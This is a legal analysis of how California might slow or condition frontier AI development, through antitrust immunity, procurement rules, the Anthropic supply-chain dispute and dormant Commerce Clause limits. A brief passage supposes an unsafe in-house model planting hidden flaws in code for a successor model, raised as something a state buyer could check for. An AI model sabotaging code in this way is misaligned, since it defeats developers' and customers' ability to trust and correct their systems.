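The attorney general has another kind of authority over OpenAI because a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. Under California law, he supervises charitable assets and can sue if a charity's directors abandon its purpose. In 2025 he used this authority to negotiate over OpenAI's restructuring, without seeking a court order. He agreed not to oppose the restructuring, and in return OpenAI promised that a safety committee of the nonprofit could require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider its mission and not shareholders' profits.

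On paper, this arrangement already gives the committee the power to stop an OpenAI release, but Bonta can't make that decision for it. He could go to court if OpenAI broke its promises, but that would be a slow response to a dangerous model. The arrangement also depends on OpenAI's history as a charity, so the state could not copy it for Google, Meta or Anthropic.

### When developers agree to slow down

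By contrast, a lawsuit in September 2026 accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Amodei had called for a slowdown that month, and the leaders of the other companies backed the idea. The claim remains unproven. The law allows executives to say in public that everyone should slow down, and allows each company to slow down on its own, but it forbids the companies from agreeing with each other to do so.

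The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors from conspiring to restrain trade. Victims can ask a court for an order ending the agreement and for three times their losses. Good intentions are a poor defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether less competition would make the public safer. If frontier developers jointly paused training to prevent a catastrophe, a court might likewise refuse to consider whether the pause made the public safer.

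A state can solve this problem by ordering the slowdown itself. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a raisin producer challenged a California program meant to keep prices up by limiting how many raisins growers could sell. Well over 90% of California's raisins went to other states or abroad. If the growers had set up the scheme privately, it would almost certainly have been illegal. The Supreme Court upheld the program because Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to restrain a state's official acts. Lawyers call this protection state-action immunity.

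A state can't simply give companies permission to conspire, however. *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980) concerned a state law that made wine merchants follow prices set by producers. The Supreme Court held that private companies can claim immunity only if the state clearly states its policy of restricting competition and actively supervises the companies' conduct. California's law met the first condition but not the second, because the state enforced the producers' prices without reviewing them. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance Co.* (1992), the Court added that officials must actually use their power of review.

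Under SB 27, a state office would set the cap and each company would have to obey it, so the companies would need no agreement among themselves and should be safe from antitrust claims for complying. They would again risk such claims if the office lacked experts and routinely approved limits that the developers had worked out together. A board of industry engineers would not reduce that risk, because in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a state board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates needs active state supervision for antitrust immunity.

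An initiative could provide the same antitrust immunity as a statute, since voters exercise the state's lawmaking power when they pass it. It is less clear that a procurement rule could, because the Supreme Court left open in *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991) whether the immunity covers a government that acts as a buyer or seller. Developers that jointly slowed their research to win California's business could therefore still face an antitrust suit.

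## When does a contracting rule become unlawful regulation?

The Constitution leaves a state more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. California could decline to buy an AI model for reasons that would not justify banning it. But the state may lose this extra freedom if it uses its contracts to control the rest of a company's business. A contracting rule meant to slow frontier research would have to use contracts in this way.

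### Choosing a trading partner

Courts have inferred from Congress's power to regulate trade between the states that states may not discriminate against interstate trade or unduly burden it, even where Congress has not acted. This rule is known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Under the market participant exception, it does not apply to a state's own buying and selling.

The Supreme Court applied the exception in *Reeves, Inc. v. Stake* (1980). South Dakota had owned a cement plant for decades and sold some of its cement out of state. During a shortage in 1978, the state decided to serve South Dakotans first. Reeves, a Wyoming concrete company that bought about 95% of its cement from the plant, had to cut production by roughly three-quarters. If South Dakota had ordered private cement makers to favor local customers, a court would almost certainly have struck down the order. But the Supreme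 Court ruled five to four that the state could favor them at its own plant, because a state running a business can generally choose its customers just as a private business can.

*White v. Massachusetts Council of Construction Employers* (1983) applied the exception to a government's contractors. Boston's mayor had ordered that city residents make up at least half the workforce on construction projects the city paid for. The order restricted whom private companies could hire, but the Court upheld it because the workers were, informally, working for the city.

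The Court found a limit in *South-Central Timber Development v. Wunnicke* (1984). Alaska offered to sell about 49 million board feet of timber on condition that the buyer process it in Alaska before shipping it out. South-Central, which exported unprocessed logs to Japan, sued. Four of the eight justices who took part concluded that the exception did not cover this condition. They reasoned that Alaska was using the sale to control the separate business of processing, in which the state took no part. Lower courts have generally followed this reasoning, although it lacked a majority.

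Justice William Rehnquist objected in dissent that Alaska could have achieved much the same thing by selling only to companies with sawmills in the state. Similarly, California could tell its AI suppliers not to train models above a certain size, or it could buy only from companies that don't. A court would probably see little difference between the two and focus on whether the state was trying to control a market in which it does no business. California buys the use of finished models and takes no part in training new ones.

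A state that loses the exception can still win if it can defend its rule under the dormant Commerce Clause, as it would any other regulation. Alaska's condition failed because it openly favored work done in Alaska. A computing limit that treated California and Texas developers alike would have a better chance.

### Using contracts to punish

Federal statutes can limit a state's purchasing too. Wisconsin refused for three years to buy from any company that had violated the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on unions, in three separate cases within five years. The state put Gould Inc., based in Illinois, on its list of violators in 1982.

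In *Wisconsin Dept. of Industry v. Gould Inc.* (1986), a unanimous Supreme Court held that the federal act preempted Wisconsin's rule. Congress had set the penalties for violating the act and put a federal board in charge of enforcing it, and Wisconsin had added its own penalty. The Court rejected the state's argument that it was only deciding how to spend its money, because the rule applied automatically to every purchase, regardless of how well the company had served the state, and its obvious purpose was to deter labor violations. Justice Harry Blackmun called the rule "tantamount to regulation". He added that the market participant exception comes from the Commerce Clause and does not give states a general right to spend as they like where Congress has legislated.

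Massachusetts won a similar-looking case in 1993, usually known as *Boston Harbor*. A state authority managing a cleanup of the harbor, expected to take about ten years and cost around $6 billion, required every contractor on the project to accept a labor agreement that recognized the unions and banned strikes. Massachusetts could not have imposed such an agreement on the whole construction industry. The Court unanimously upheld it for the cleanup because a private developer might well have wanted the same agreement to finish a large project without strikes. Wisconsin, by contrast, had punished companies for conduct unrelated to their work for the state.

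The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, treats a contracting rule as purchasing, not regulation, if it passes either of two tests. A rule passes the first if the government is mainly trying to get goods or services that suit its needs, as a private buyer would. It passes the second if it is narrow enough to suggest that the government is solving a particular purchasing problem and not pursuing a general policy.

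The court used this test in *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2007). The air-quality agency for the Los Angeles area had required operators of buses, street sweepers, garbage trucks and other fleets to choose cleaner vehicles when they bought new ones. Engine makers argued that the federal Clean Air Act preempted these rules, because it generally bars states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles. The Ninth Circuit upheld the rules for fleets belonging to state and local governments. It reasoned that a public buyer, like a private one, may care about more than price. California can therefore pursue a policy goal, such as cleaner air or safer AI, as long as it does so through its own purchases.

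California governments have also lost cases of this kind. The state barred employers that received state grants or program funds from spending the money to campaign for or against unions, and the Supreme Court held in *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008) that federal labor law preempted the ban. In *American Trucking Associations v. City of Los Angeles* (2013), the city's port required trucking companies to sign agreements about parking and displaying placards, and terminal operators faced criminal penalties if they let in trucks without an agreement. The Court unanimously found that the requirements had the force of law, even though they were contract terms. An AI contracting rule would look more like regulation if the state attached penalties that an ordinary customer could not impose.

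In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down the Massachusetts law against companies that did business in Burma. Three months after Massachusetts passed the law, Congress had authorized federal sanctions on Burma and let the president tighten or lift them as conditions changed. The Court held that the state law interfered with this federal policy. Massachusetts penalized companies and activities that Congress had left alone, and the president could not offer Burma relief from the state's penalties in return for reforms. The Court cited *Gould* in rejecting the argument that Massachusetts was only spending its own money. It did not decide whether the law also violated the Commerce Clause, although the appeals court had found that it did.

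The Burma law failed even though Massachusetts and Congress both wanted to put pressure on the Burmese government. If Congress gave a federal office the power to decide when frontier developers must slow down, a state purchasing ban with a different threshold could fail for the same reason, even if the state and Congress both wanted safer AI.

*Gould*, *Brown*, *American Trucking* and *Crosby* each depended on a federal statute. Federal labor law displaces an unusually wide range of state rules, and Congress has passed nothing comparable on training AI models. A developer that relied on *Gould* today would struggle to identify a federal law that California had interfered with.

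Wisconsin's list resembles Executive Order N-5-26's proposed bar on companies that lose court cases over privacy or civil liberties. That bar would be fairly safe if it were based on violations of California law, which the state may enforce as it chooses. It would be riskier if it added a penalty for violating a federal law that Congress meant only federal agencies to enforce.

### Retaliation against contractors

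A state can also violate the First Amendment in how it chooses contractors. Keen Umbehr hauled trash for Wabaunsee County in Kansas and often criticized its commissioners, who voted to end his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work because of their speech on public matters. The protection is weaker than an ordinary citizen's. Courts weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interest in running its services well, using a test first developed for public employees. The government also wins if it shows it would have ended the contract regardless of the speech.

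On the same day, the Court decided *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*. Northlake, Illinois, kept a list of towing companies that it called in turn, and it dropped one after the owner refused to contribute to the mayor's campaign and supported his opponent. The Court held that a city may not demand political loyalty as a condition of such work, even though the company had no right to stay on the list for any fixed time.

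*Umbehr* did not decide whether a company that has never had a contract gets the same protection. The Ninth Circuit has applied similar reasoning to a refusal to award new contracts, and to a California school district that stopped sending pupils on field trips to a farm after its owner posted controversial tweets. A frontier developer without a state contract could therefore probably sue California for retaliation.

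This matters because frontier developers regularly lobby and publish opinions about AI laws. Suppose a developer campaigned against SB 27 and the state canceled its contract a week later. The timing would suggest retaliation, and a hostile post by the governor would be stronger evidence. The state could defend the cancellation much more easily if it had already published a standard that the company failed to meet.

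The Constitution also limits the terms of the contract. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), Congress had required groups that received federal money for fighting HIV to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court held that this was an unconstitutional condition, meaning a term that makes a public benefit or contract depend on giving up a constitutional right. The government could control what the groups did with its money, but it could not use the money to make them profess a belief as their own.

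California could therefore require an AI supplier to report on its safety tests, but it should not require the company to declare that superintelligence is dangerous or to support a pause. A promise not to train large models is harder to classify. It restricts what a company does, so the *Alliance* ruling would help a developer only if a court treated training a model as speech.

### The Defense Department's case against Anthropic

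On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. He said that if the company refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

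In early March, the department formally labeled Anthropic a risk under two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge the labels in separate courts, because Congress requires disputes under one of the statutes to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

The government argued that it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, and that it would have seen the same risk if the company had said nothing in public. It also said it could not trust Anthropic not to tamper with a future version of Claude. Anthropic replied that it had no way to alter or shut down a model once the department was running it, and that the government was punishing the company for its public views on AI safety. Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that the government could just not buy Claude if it did not suit them, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can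 Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The evidence of retaliation was unusually strong. Hegseth had publicly accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and the four-page memo justifying the label cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the label, the memo's author emailed Anthropic to say they were "very close" to a deal. Lin found it hard to believe that the memo's author really saw the company as a saboteur.

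Lin also distinguished the government's power as a party to a contract from its power as a sovereign. The Defense Department was free to choose another supplier, but a permanent government-wide ban and an order for private companies to cut all ties with Anthropic went far beyond ending a contract. Lin therefore refused to apply the more lenient *Umbehr* approach, and added that the government would have lost under it anyway. The government had also violated due process by acting without giving Anthropic notice or a chance to respond.

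On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other label by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding that the department acted because of Anthropic's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential". The majority agreed that the company's advocacy was protected speech but did not think it had caused the exclusion. It also held that the 2018 statute behind this label covers a supplier that shapes how its product behaves, whatever the supplier's motives. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between obeying the secretary and becoming a national security threat.

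The two courts disagreed partly because they reviewed different actions. Lin considered the president's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, which were much broader than the exclusion before the D.C. Circuit. The statute in her case also defined a supply-chain risk more narrowly, and the D.C. Circuit said it did not dispute her reading of it. But the difference between the statutes doesn't explain why the courts also disagreed about the department's reasons for turning against Anthropic.

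The label under the 2018 statute remains in force. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favored the executive.

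### What would bind a state

Neither ruling binds California, because Lin is a trial judge, whose decisions are not binding precedent for other judges, and the D.C. Circuit has no authority over California courts. The two procurement statutes apply only to the federal government. A state purchasing office also could not expect the deference that judges give the military on national security.

The constitutional principles apply to states because the Fourteenth Amendment extends free speech and due process to them. *Umbehr* and *O'Hare* both involved local governments. If California copied Hegseth and told its contractors to drop Claude even in their private work, it would face much the same objections. A state should also give a developer the evidence and a chance to respond before blacklisting it, because Lin treated the opportunity to compete for government contracts on equal terms as a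 legally protected interest, at least when the government takes it away while damaging a company's reputation.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning would help a state that acted more calmly. If California put a testing requirement in its standard contract and a developer refused to sign, the state could argue that it rejected the company over a contract term. The argument would be stronger if every supplier faced the same term and the state did no more than decline to buy.

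### Three rules California might try

Suppose California considered three contracting rules. The first would require an outside safety test of any model the state buys. The second would exclude every company that trains models above a computing limit, anywhere in the world. The third would exclude one developer by name.

| Legal question | Test of the purchased model | Exclusion above a training limit | Exclusion of one named company |
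| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the market participant exception apply? | Almost certainly | Probably not | Probably |
| Could existing federal law preempt it, as in *Gould*? | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Only if it punishes a federal violation |
| Does it threaten free speech? | Hardly | Only if training is speech | Yes, if it follows criticism or lobbying |
| Does it raise due process problems? | Few | Few, if the limit is clear | Many, without notice and a hearing |

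The testing rule resembles the purchase of cleaner street sweepers, because the state would be choosing a feature of the product it buys. Private customers also ask for security tests. A developer might object if the test covered dangers unrelated to the state's own use. For example, a department that uses a chatbot to answer tax questions has an obvious interest in whether it leaks taxpayers' data, but a less obvious one in whether it could help a terrorist make a virus. Even the virus test would probably survive, though, because under *Engine Manufacturers* the state may care about the public effects of what it buys.

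The training limit has little to do with the product. It could exclude a developer whose chatbot was safe because of an unreleased model in a data center in Texas. The state's main aim would clearly be to change the company's research, so the rule would probably fail the first of the Ninth Circuit's questions, and the second too if it covered all state purchases. This might not matter much for now, because the state could still defend the rule under the dormant Commerce Clause and there is no conflicting federal training law. If Congress passed one, the rule would be at serious risk of preemption.

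The freedom to choose trading partners in *Reeves* would most directly cover a ban on one company, but the state's reason for the ban would also matter. California could probably drop a supplier whose model had leaked confidential records, but dropping OpenAI because it opposed a bill would be retaliation. A statute that named the company would also raise the Constitution's prohibition on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular person or group without a trial. In *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), however, the D.C. Circuit upheld an act of Congress that banned a Russian company's software from federal computers by name, because it decided that Congress was protecting the computers and not punishing the company. A state with a good security reason could make the same argument.

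The testing rule is by far the safest legally because it applies only to the purchased product. For the same reason, it would restrain frontier developers least.

The state could go a little further by asking how a developer built and protected the model it sells. Private customers inspect their suppliers' factories, and an AI developer's internal systems could affect its product. If an unsafe in-house model writes the code for the next version of Claude, for example, it might leave hidden flaws in that version. California could reasonably ask for evidence that the developer had checked for such flaws. A limit on how fast the developer may do its research would be much harder to justify as a customer's concern.

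### Are procurement rules nearly immune from challenge?

A developer that sued over a state procurement rule would have little chance of winning if the rule only set standards for what the state buys, applied to every supplier and didn't punish anyone for speaking.

The claim is much too strong for rules that try to change what a company does elsewhere. Wisconsin, Massachusetts and California have all lost such cases in the Supreme Court, which has never accepted that a state can avoid federal law just by using its spending power. Writing a rule into a contract may even attract a lawsuit if officials announce, as they did in N-5-26, that they want to use procurement to shape the market, because a developer's lawyers would quote that as evidence that the state was regulating.

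The gap in federal law currently gives ambitious state rules more protection than those defeats suggest, though Congress could close it. Companies may also be reluctant to sue a customer, or may lose too little in sales to justify the cost or publicity of a lawsuit. Massachusetts enforced its Burma law for about two years before a federal judge ruled against it in 1998.

A frontier developer that could do without California's business might ignore a training limit at first. It would be more likely to sue if other states copied the limit or private customers began to adopt it, so the risk of a lawsuit would grow as the rule became more effective.

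## Can one state regulate AI development that crosses state lines?

California can probably limit frontier research inside its borders. It can probably also set conditions on the models that companies sell to Californians, even if those conditions change what the companies do in Texas. It would have much more trouble punishing a company directly for a training run in Texas. These limits come from the dormant Commerce Clause, which courts apply through three tests. No court appears to have decided how the clause applies to a frontier AI law.

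### The three tests

A state law is most likely to be struck down if it discriminates against out-of-state commerce. In *Philadelphia v. New Jersey* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a New Jersey law that closed the state's landfills to other states' garbage. According to the Congressional Research Service (2023), a law that clearly discriminates survives only if it serves a legitimate local purpose and the state has no reasonable nondiscriminatory alternative. A California law that required safety tests only for models built in other states would almost certainly fail that test.

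A state also may not control business that takes place wholly outside its borders. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that made beer shippers promise that their prices in Connecticut were no higher than in neighboring states. The law restricted what shippers could charge in Massachusetts. The Court has not applied this rule in recent decades, according to the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog hosted by Reason, and judges disagree about how much of it still applies.

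Even a law that treats everyone alike can be struck down if it disrupts interstate trade too much. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), Arizona ordered a company to pack its Arizona-grown cantaloupes in the state, mainly so that Arizona growers would get credit for good melons. The company already packed them 31 miles away in California and would have had to spend about $200,000 on a new plant. The Court ruled against Arizona, holding that a law that treats everyone alike is invalid if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

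### Proposition 12 and the pork producers

The closest precedent for an AI ballot measure is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It concerned Proposition 12, a 2018 California initiative on farm animals. Proposition 12 bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in, or from their offspring, wherever the pigs were raised. According to the producers' petition to the Court, Californians eat 13% of the country's pork but raise hardly any pigs.

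Two farm groups sued, estimating that the measure would raise farmers' production costs by 9.2%, with most of the expense falling on other states, according to the opinion as published by FindLaw. They admitted that 28% of the industry had already moved pregnant pigs into group housing, but even some of those farms would have to change. Meat from one pig goes to customers in many states, so a farmer would have to raise the pig in a larger pen even if only some of its meat were sold in California.

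The producers conceded that Proposition 12 didn't discriminate, because California pig farmers faced the same rule. They argued instead that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce in other states. All nine justices rejected this argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the main opinion, reasoned that nearly every state law has some effect elsewhere. He read *Healy* and similar decisions as cases about states protecting their own businesses.

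The justices split over the burden test from *Pike*:

| Justices | Did the producers plausibly allege a substantial burden? | Could a court weigh it against the benefits? | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Uphold |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes, if the burden is substantial | Uphold |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Uphold |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send the case back |

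Five justices thus thought the alleged burden was substantial, and six thought courts could weigh burdens against benefits in a case like this. But only four held both views, and a challenger needs a majority that holds both. Amy Coney Barrett, whose vote saved the law, accepted that the costs were heavy and fell mostly outside California, but she saw no way for a judge to compare those costs with the moral value of treating pigs better.

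A company challenging an AI law could have a stronger case than the pork producers did. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed to estimated costs of $290–348 million across the pork industry. If a research cap delayed a model and cost Anthropic 1% of a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate, Anthropic alone would lose $680 million. A burden that large might have persuaded Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. The company would still have to convince a majority that the burden was clearly excessive compared with the law's benefit, which for an AI safety law could include preventing many deaths.

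### Why a popular vote doesn't help

About 63% of voters supported Proposition 12, but the Court judged it by the same standards as any other state law. The Court had already explained in *Citizens Against Rent Control v. Berkeley* (1981), when it struck down a local California ballot measure on campaign contributions, that the federal Constitution binds voters just as it binds legislators.

Arguments made to voters can hurt a measure in court. In 1998, South Dakota's voters amended their state constitution to restrict corporate farming. A federal appeals court struck down the amendment in *South Dakota Farm Bureau v. Hazeltine* (2003), partly because the official ballot pamphlet had warned voters about out-of-state companies taking over the state's farms. Supporters of an AI initiative should therefore not promise that it will protect Californian companies from rivals in Texas.

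### What lower courts have done since 2023

The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, applied the extraterritoriality test against Minnesota in *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025), so the phrase "Extraterritoriality Is Dead" in the subtitle of Denning's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) goes a little too far. Minnesota had limited price increases on generic drugs that eventually reached its residents. Manufacturers usually sell these drugs to national wholesalers, often in other states, and the wholesalers resell them to pharmacies. The court held that Minnesota was controlling the price of sales outside its borders, which it could not do even if it treated all manufacturers alike. The injunction protects only sales made outside Minnesota, according to Justia's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison*.

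This could matter for AI because developers also have wholesale customers. A Nevada software firm might pay OpenAI for access to a model and sell a product built on it to Californians. If California regulated OpenAI's contract with the Nevada firm, OpenAI could compare itself to the drug manufacturers. California could reply that the Eighth Circuit's ruling was about price controls and doesn't bind courts in California.

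The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California, decided two important cases before *Ross*. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies* (2015), it considered a California law that gave artists 5% of the price when someone resold their work. The law covered sales anywhere in the country if the seller lived in California. The court struck down that part, so California could not regulate a sale in New York just because the seller lived in California. In *Daniels Sharpsmart v. Smith* (2018), the court stopped California from penalizing a company for how it disposed of Californian medical waste in Kentucky and Indiana.

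The Ninth Circuit has been more willing to uphold California's rules when they govern access to the state's own market. In *Rocky Mountain Farmers Union v. Corey* (2013), it allowed California to rate fuels sold there by all the emissions from producing them, including emissions in the Midwest. After *Ross*, it upheld a rule in *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025) that denied California cardroom licenses to anyone who owned more than 1% of a casino business, even a legal one in another state. Cardroom owners could still invest more than that in Nevada casinos if they gave up their California licenses. The court also rejected another pork-industry challenge to Proposition 12 in 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

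These cases suggest that California is legally safer withholding something it controls, such as a license or access to its customers, than ordering a company to change its conduct in another state. The distinction can look artificial because the practical result can be the same, but a careful drafter can use it.

### Why AI is harder to divide than pork

A state rule about how frontier models are trained is likely to affect everyone who uses them. A developer trains one model at enormous expense and serves it to customers everywhere. It could train a separate model for California, but hardly any developer would do so just to satisfy one state. A pork company, by contrast, can raise some pigs in larger pens and track their meat to California, which costs money but can leave the rest of the herd as it was.

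Rules about how a finished model behaves are easier to confine to one state. A developer can estimate where a user is from their internet address and billing details. This was much less practical in the 1990s, and a federal judge struck down New York's internet indecency law in *American Library Association v. Pataki* (1997) because websites couldn't keep New Yorkers out. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that services can now adapt to each state, which weakens this kind of objection. CNN made a similar objection to a California law that could have required captions on its online videos. The Ninth Circuit rejected it in 2014 because CNN could add captions for California visitors alone.

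AI companies can also change or withhold their products in a single state. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reported that xAI had changed its Grok chatbot in Minnesota before a court had ruled on the state's ban on AI tools that make nude images of real people. A developer could withhold a model from Californians if it didn't want to meet the state's training rules. Some people would get around the block by disguising their location, but a law could require developers to take only reasonable precautions against this.

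Openly released models are the hardest to regulate without affecting other states. Once Meta publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them in Nevada and run the model in California, so Meta can't leave the California market without keeping the weights from everyone. A law that made Meta liable for every later use in California could effectively control a release made anywhere. Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by regulating only models that a company itself offers to Californians, but the law then wouldn't cover downloaded copies.

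### Four ways to write an AI law

The easiest limit to defend would apply to frontier research done in California. It wouldn't favor local companies, and most of the companies it restrained would be Californian. In *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery Co.* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on plastic milk containers and observed that harm to major local businesses is a powerful safeguard against legislative abuse, because those businesses can fight the law at home. OpenAI and Anthropic have the means to do that in California.

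A limit on computers in California would achieve little, since the largest data centers are elsewhere. The state could forbid staff in San Francisco to direct a training run above a certain size, wherever the machines are. That would regulate people working in California, but a developer would argue that the real target was a data center in, say, Indiana. *Sharpsmart* shows that a connection to California doesn't always make it lawful for the state to regulate conduct in another state. A research cap that covers a company's computing everywhere, as the one in SB 27 might, raises the same problem.

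A condition on sales would look more like Proposition 12. California could forbid companies to offer Californians a model that independent evaluators had not tested, or one trained with more than a set amount of computing. The condition could cover developers in Texas or China as well as San Francisco. The violation would be the sale in California, even though a company might have to change its work elsewhere to comply. Among designs that would slow development, this one has the strongest protection under *Ross*.

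The protection is weaker if the condition has nothing to do with the product. Proposition 12 governs the pigs that produced the meat, not the farmer's other pigs. California would be going further if it banned an old, well-tested model because its developer was training a dangerous new one in-house. Justice Brett Kavanaugh worried in *Ross* that a state might next ban goods from companies that paid workers less than $20 an hour. *Flynt* helps California, but a cardroom owner's casino investments have an obvious connection to gambling regulation. A court might want an equally clear connection between the two models.

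California's legal case would be weakest if it fined any company that carried out a large training run anywhere in the country. Gorsuch distinguished *Ross* from an earlier case about a law that regulated transactions in other states between people with no connection to the enacting state. If SpaceX trained a model in Tennessee, directed the work entirely from Texas and never offered the model in California, California would almost certainly lose. The fine would probably also violate due process, which requires some connection between a state and the conduct it punishes.

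The result is less certain for a company based in San Francisco. California can regulate its own companies in many ways, and *Sam Francis* may be a weaker precedent since *Ross*. Still, a lawmaker seeking to influence training in Indiana would be wiser to set a condition on sales than to rely on the company's address. State courts might also uphold a vaguely worded law by reading it to cover only conduct or sales in California, but the law would then no longer regulate training elsewhere.

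A disclosure duty such as SB 53's is unlikely to fail any of the three tests. Although it covers work in other states, a developer can usually comply with one document for the whole country. A duty that must be met before release could be more vulnerable. In a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, the appellate lawyer William Jay objects to laws that forbid a company to release a model anywhere until it has filed paperwork with one state. A legislature could avoid this objection by delaying only the release to its own residents.

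### The dispute over state AI laws

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, has made the best-known argument against these laws. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), who work for the firm, say that Congress should govern how companies build models and the states should police harmful uses, such as fraud. They argue that laws like New York's RAISE Act impose large costs on other states for doubtful benefits. Developers can't avoid the law by leaving New York, because others may use their models there. Many also offer their products for free, so they can't cover the costs by raising prices.

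Perault and Ramaswamy make a good point about open models, but their other arguments are weaker against laws aimed at the largest companies. They worry mostly about startups without a legal department, but SB 53's heavier duties don't apply to such companies. They also write that nothing in the RAISE Act strengthened protection against harm, although the version they criticized still included the ban on risky releases. And they count the four dissenters in *Ross* as votes to strike down Proposition 12, when those justices wanted only to let a lower court apply the burden test.

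Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI replies that judges shouldn't second-guess a legislature's view of whether a safety law will work. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, calls the Commerce Clause argument "legally dubious" when applied to the state laws its supporters usually challenge. He notes that the Court in *Pike* said the case did not involve a safety law, and that it had long accepted local safety rules. He thinks a state would be more likely to lose if it burdened out-of-state developers to help its own.

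Bullock is probably right about disclosure laws, but calling a law a safety measure doesn't guarantee that courts will uphold it. Iowa banned 65-foot double trailers, which it said were dangerous. Most nearby states allowed them, so trucking companies had to drive around Iowa or use smaller trucks. In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), the Supreme Court struck down the ban after trial evidence suggested that the trailers were about as safe as the trucks Iowa permitted. If California slowed frontier research, it should be ready to show, with evidence such as incident reports and test results, that the danger was real and the limit would reduce it.

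Bullock's reply also concentrates on the burden test and says little about a direct limit on training in another state, an area where the law is less settled. *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a memo for the startup group American Innovators Network, finds the law unclear when a state directly regulates conduct without distinguishing between its own territory and the rest of the country.

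Some opponents of state laws have started looking for other arguments. *The Obstruction Doctrine*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, concedes that *Ross* narrowed the Commerce Clause and proposes a separate rule against state laws that undermine the union. No court has to accept a new doctrine, and this one would require judges to decide which laws are that harmful. On the other side, a series in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that Congress should judge whether state AI laws burden trade too much, and suggests that courts could dismiss some federal suits on this basis. Congress can override a state law it dislikes, so making it responsible for the decision makes some sense.

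### The lawsuits of 2026

The Trump administration adopted the Commerce Clause argument in its December 2025 order on state AI laws. The next month, the Justice Department set up a group of lawyers to challenge such laws in court. The group's first chance came in April 2026, when xAI sued Colorado over a law on discrimination by AI systems and claimed, among other things, that the law regulated companies outside the state.

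The federal government joined the lawsuit, but its complaint relied on equal protection and did not mention effects on interstate trade, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The government's lawyers could easily have added a Commerce Clause argument if they had thought it was strong, though they may have preferred to attack the law's treatment of race and sex.

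Colorado agreed to pause enforcement, so the court did not have to decide whether the law was valid. The pause would last until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, as NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026) reported. State lawmakers meanwhile worked on a narrower version of the law.

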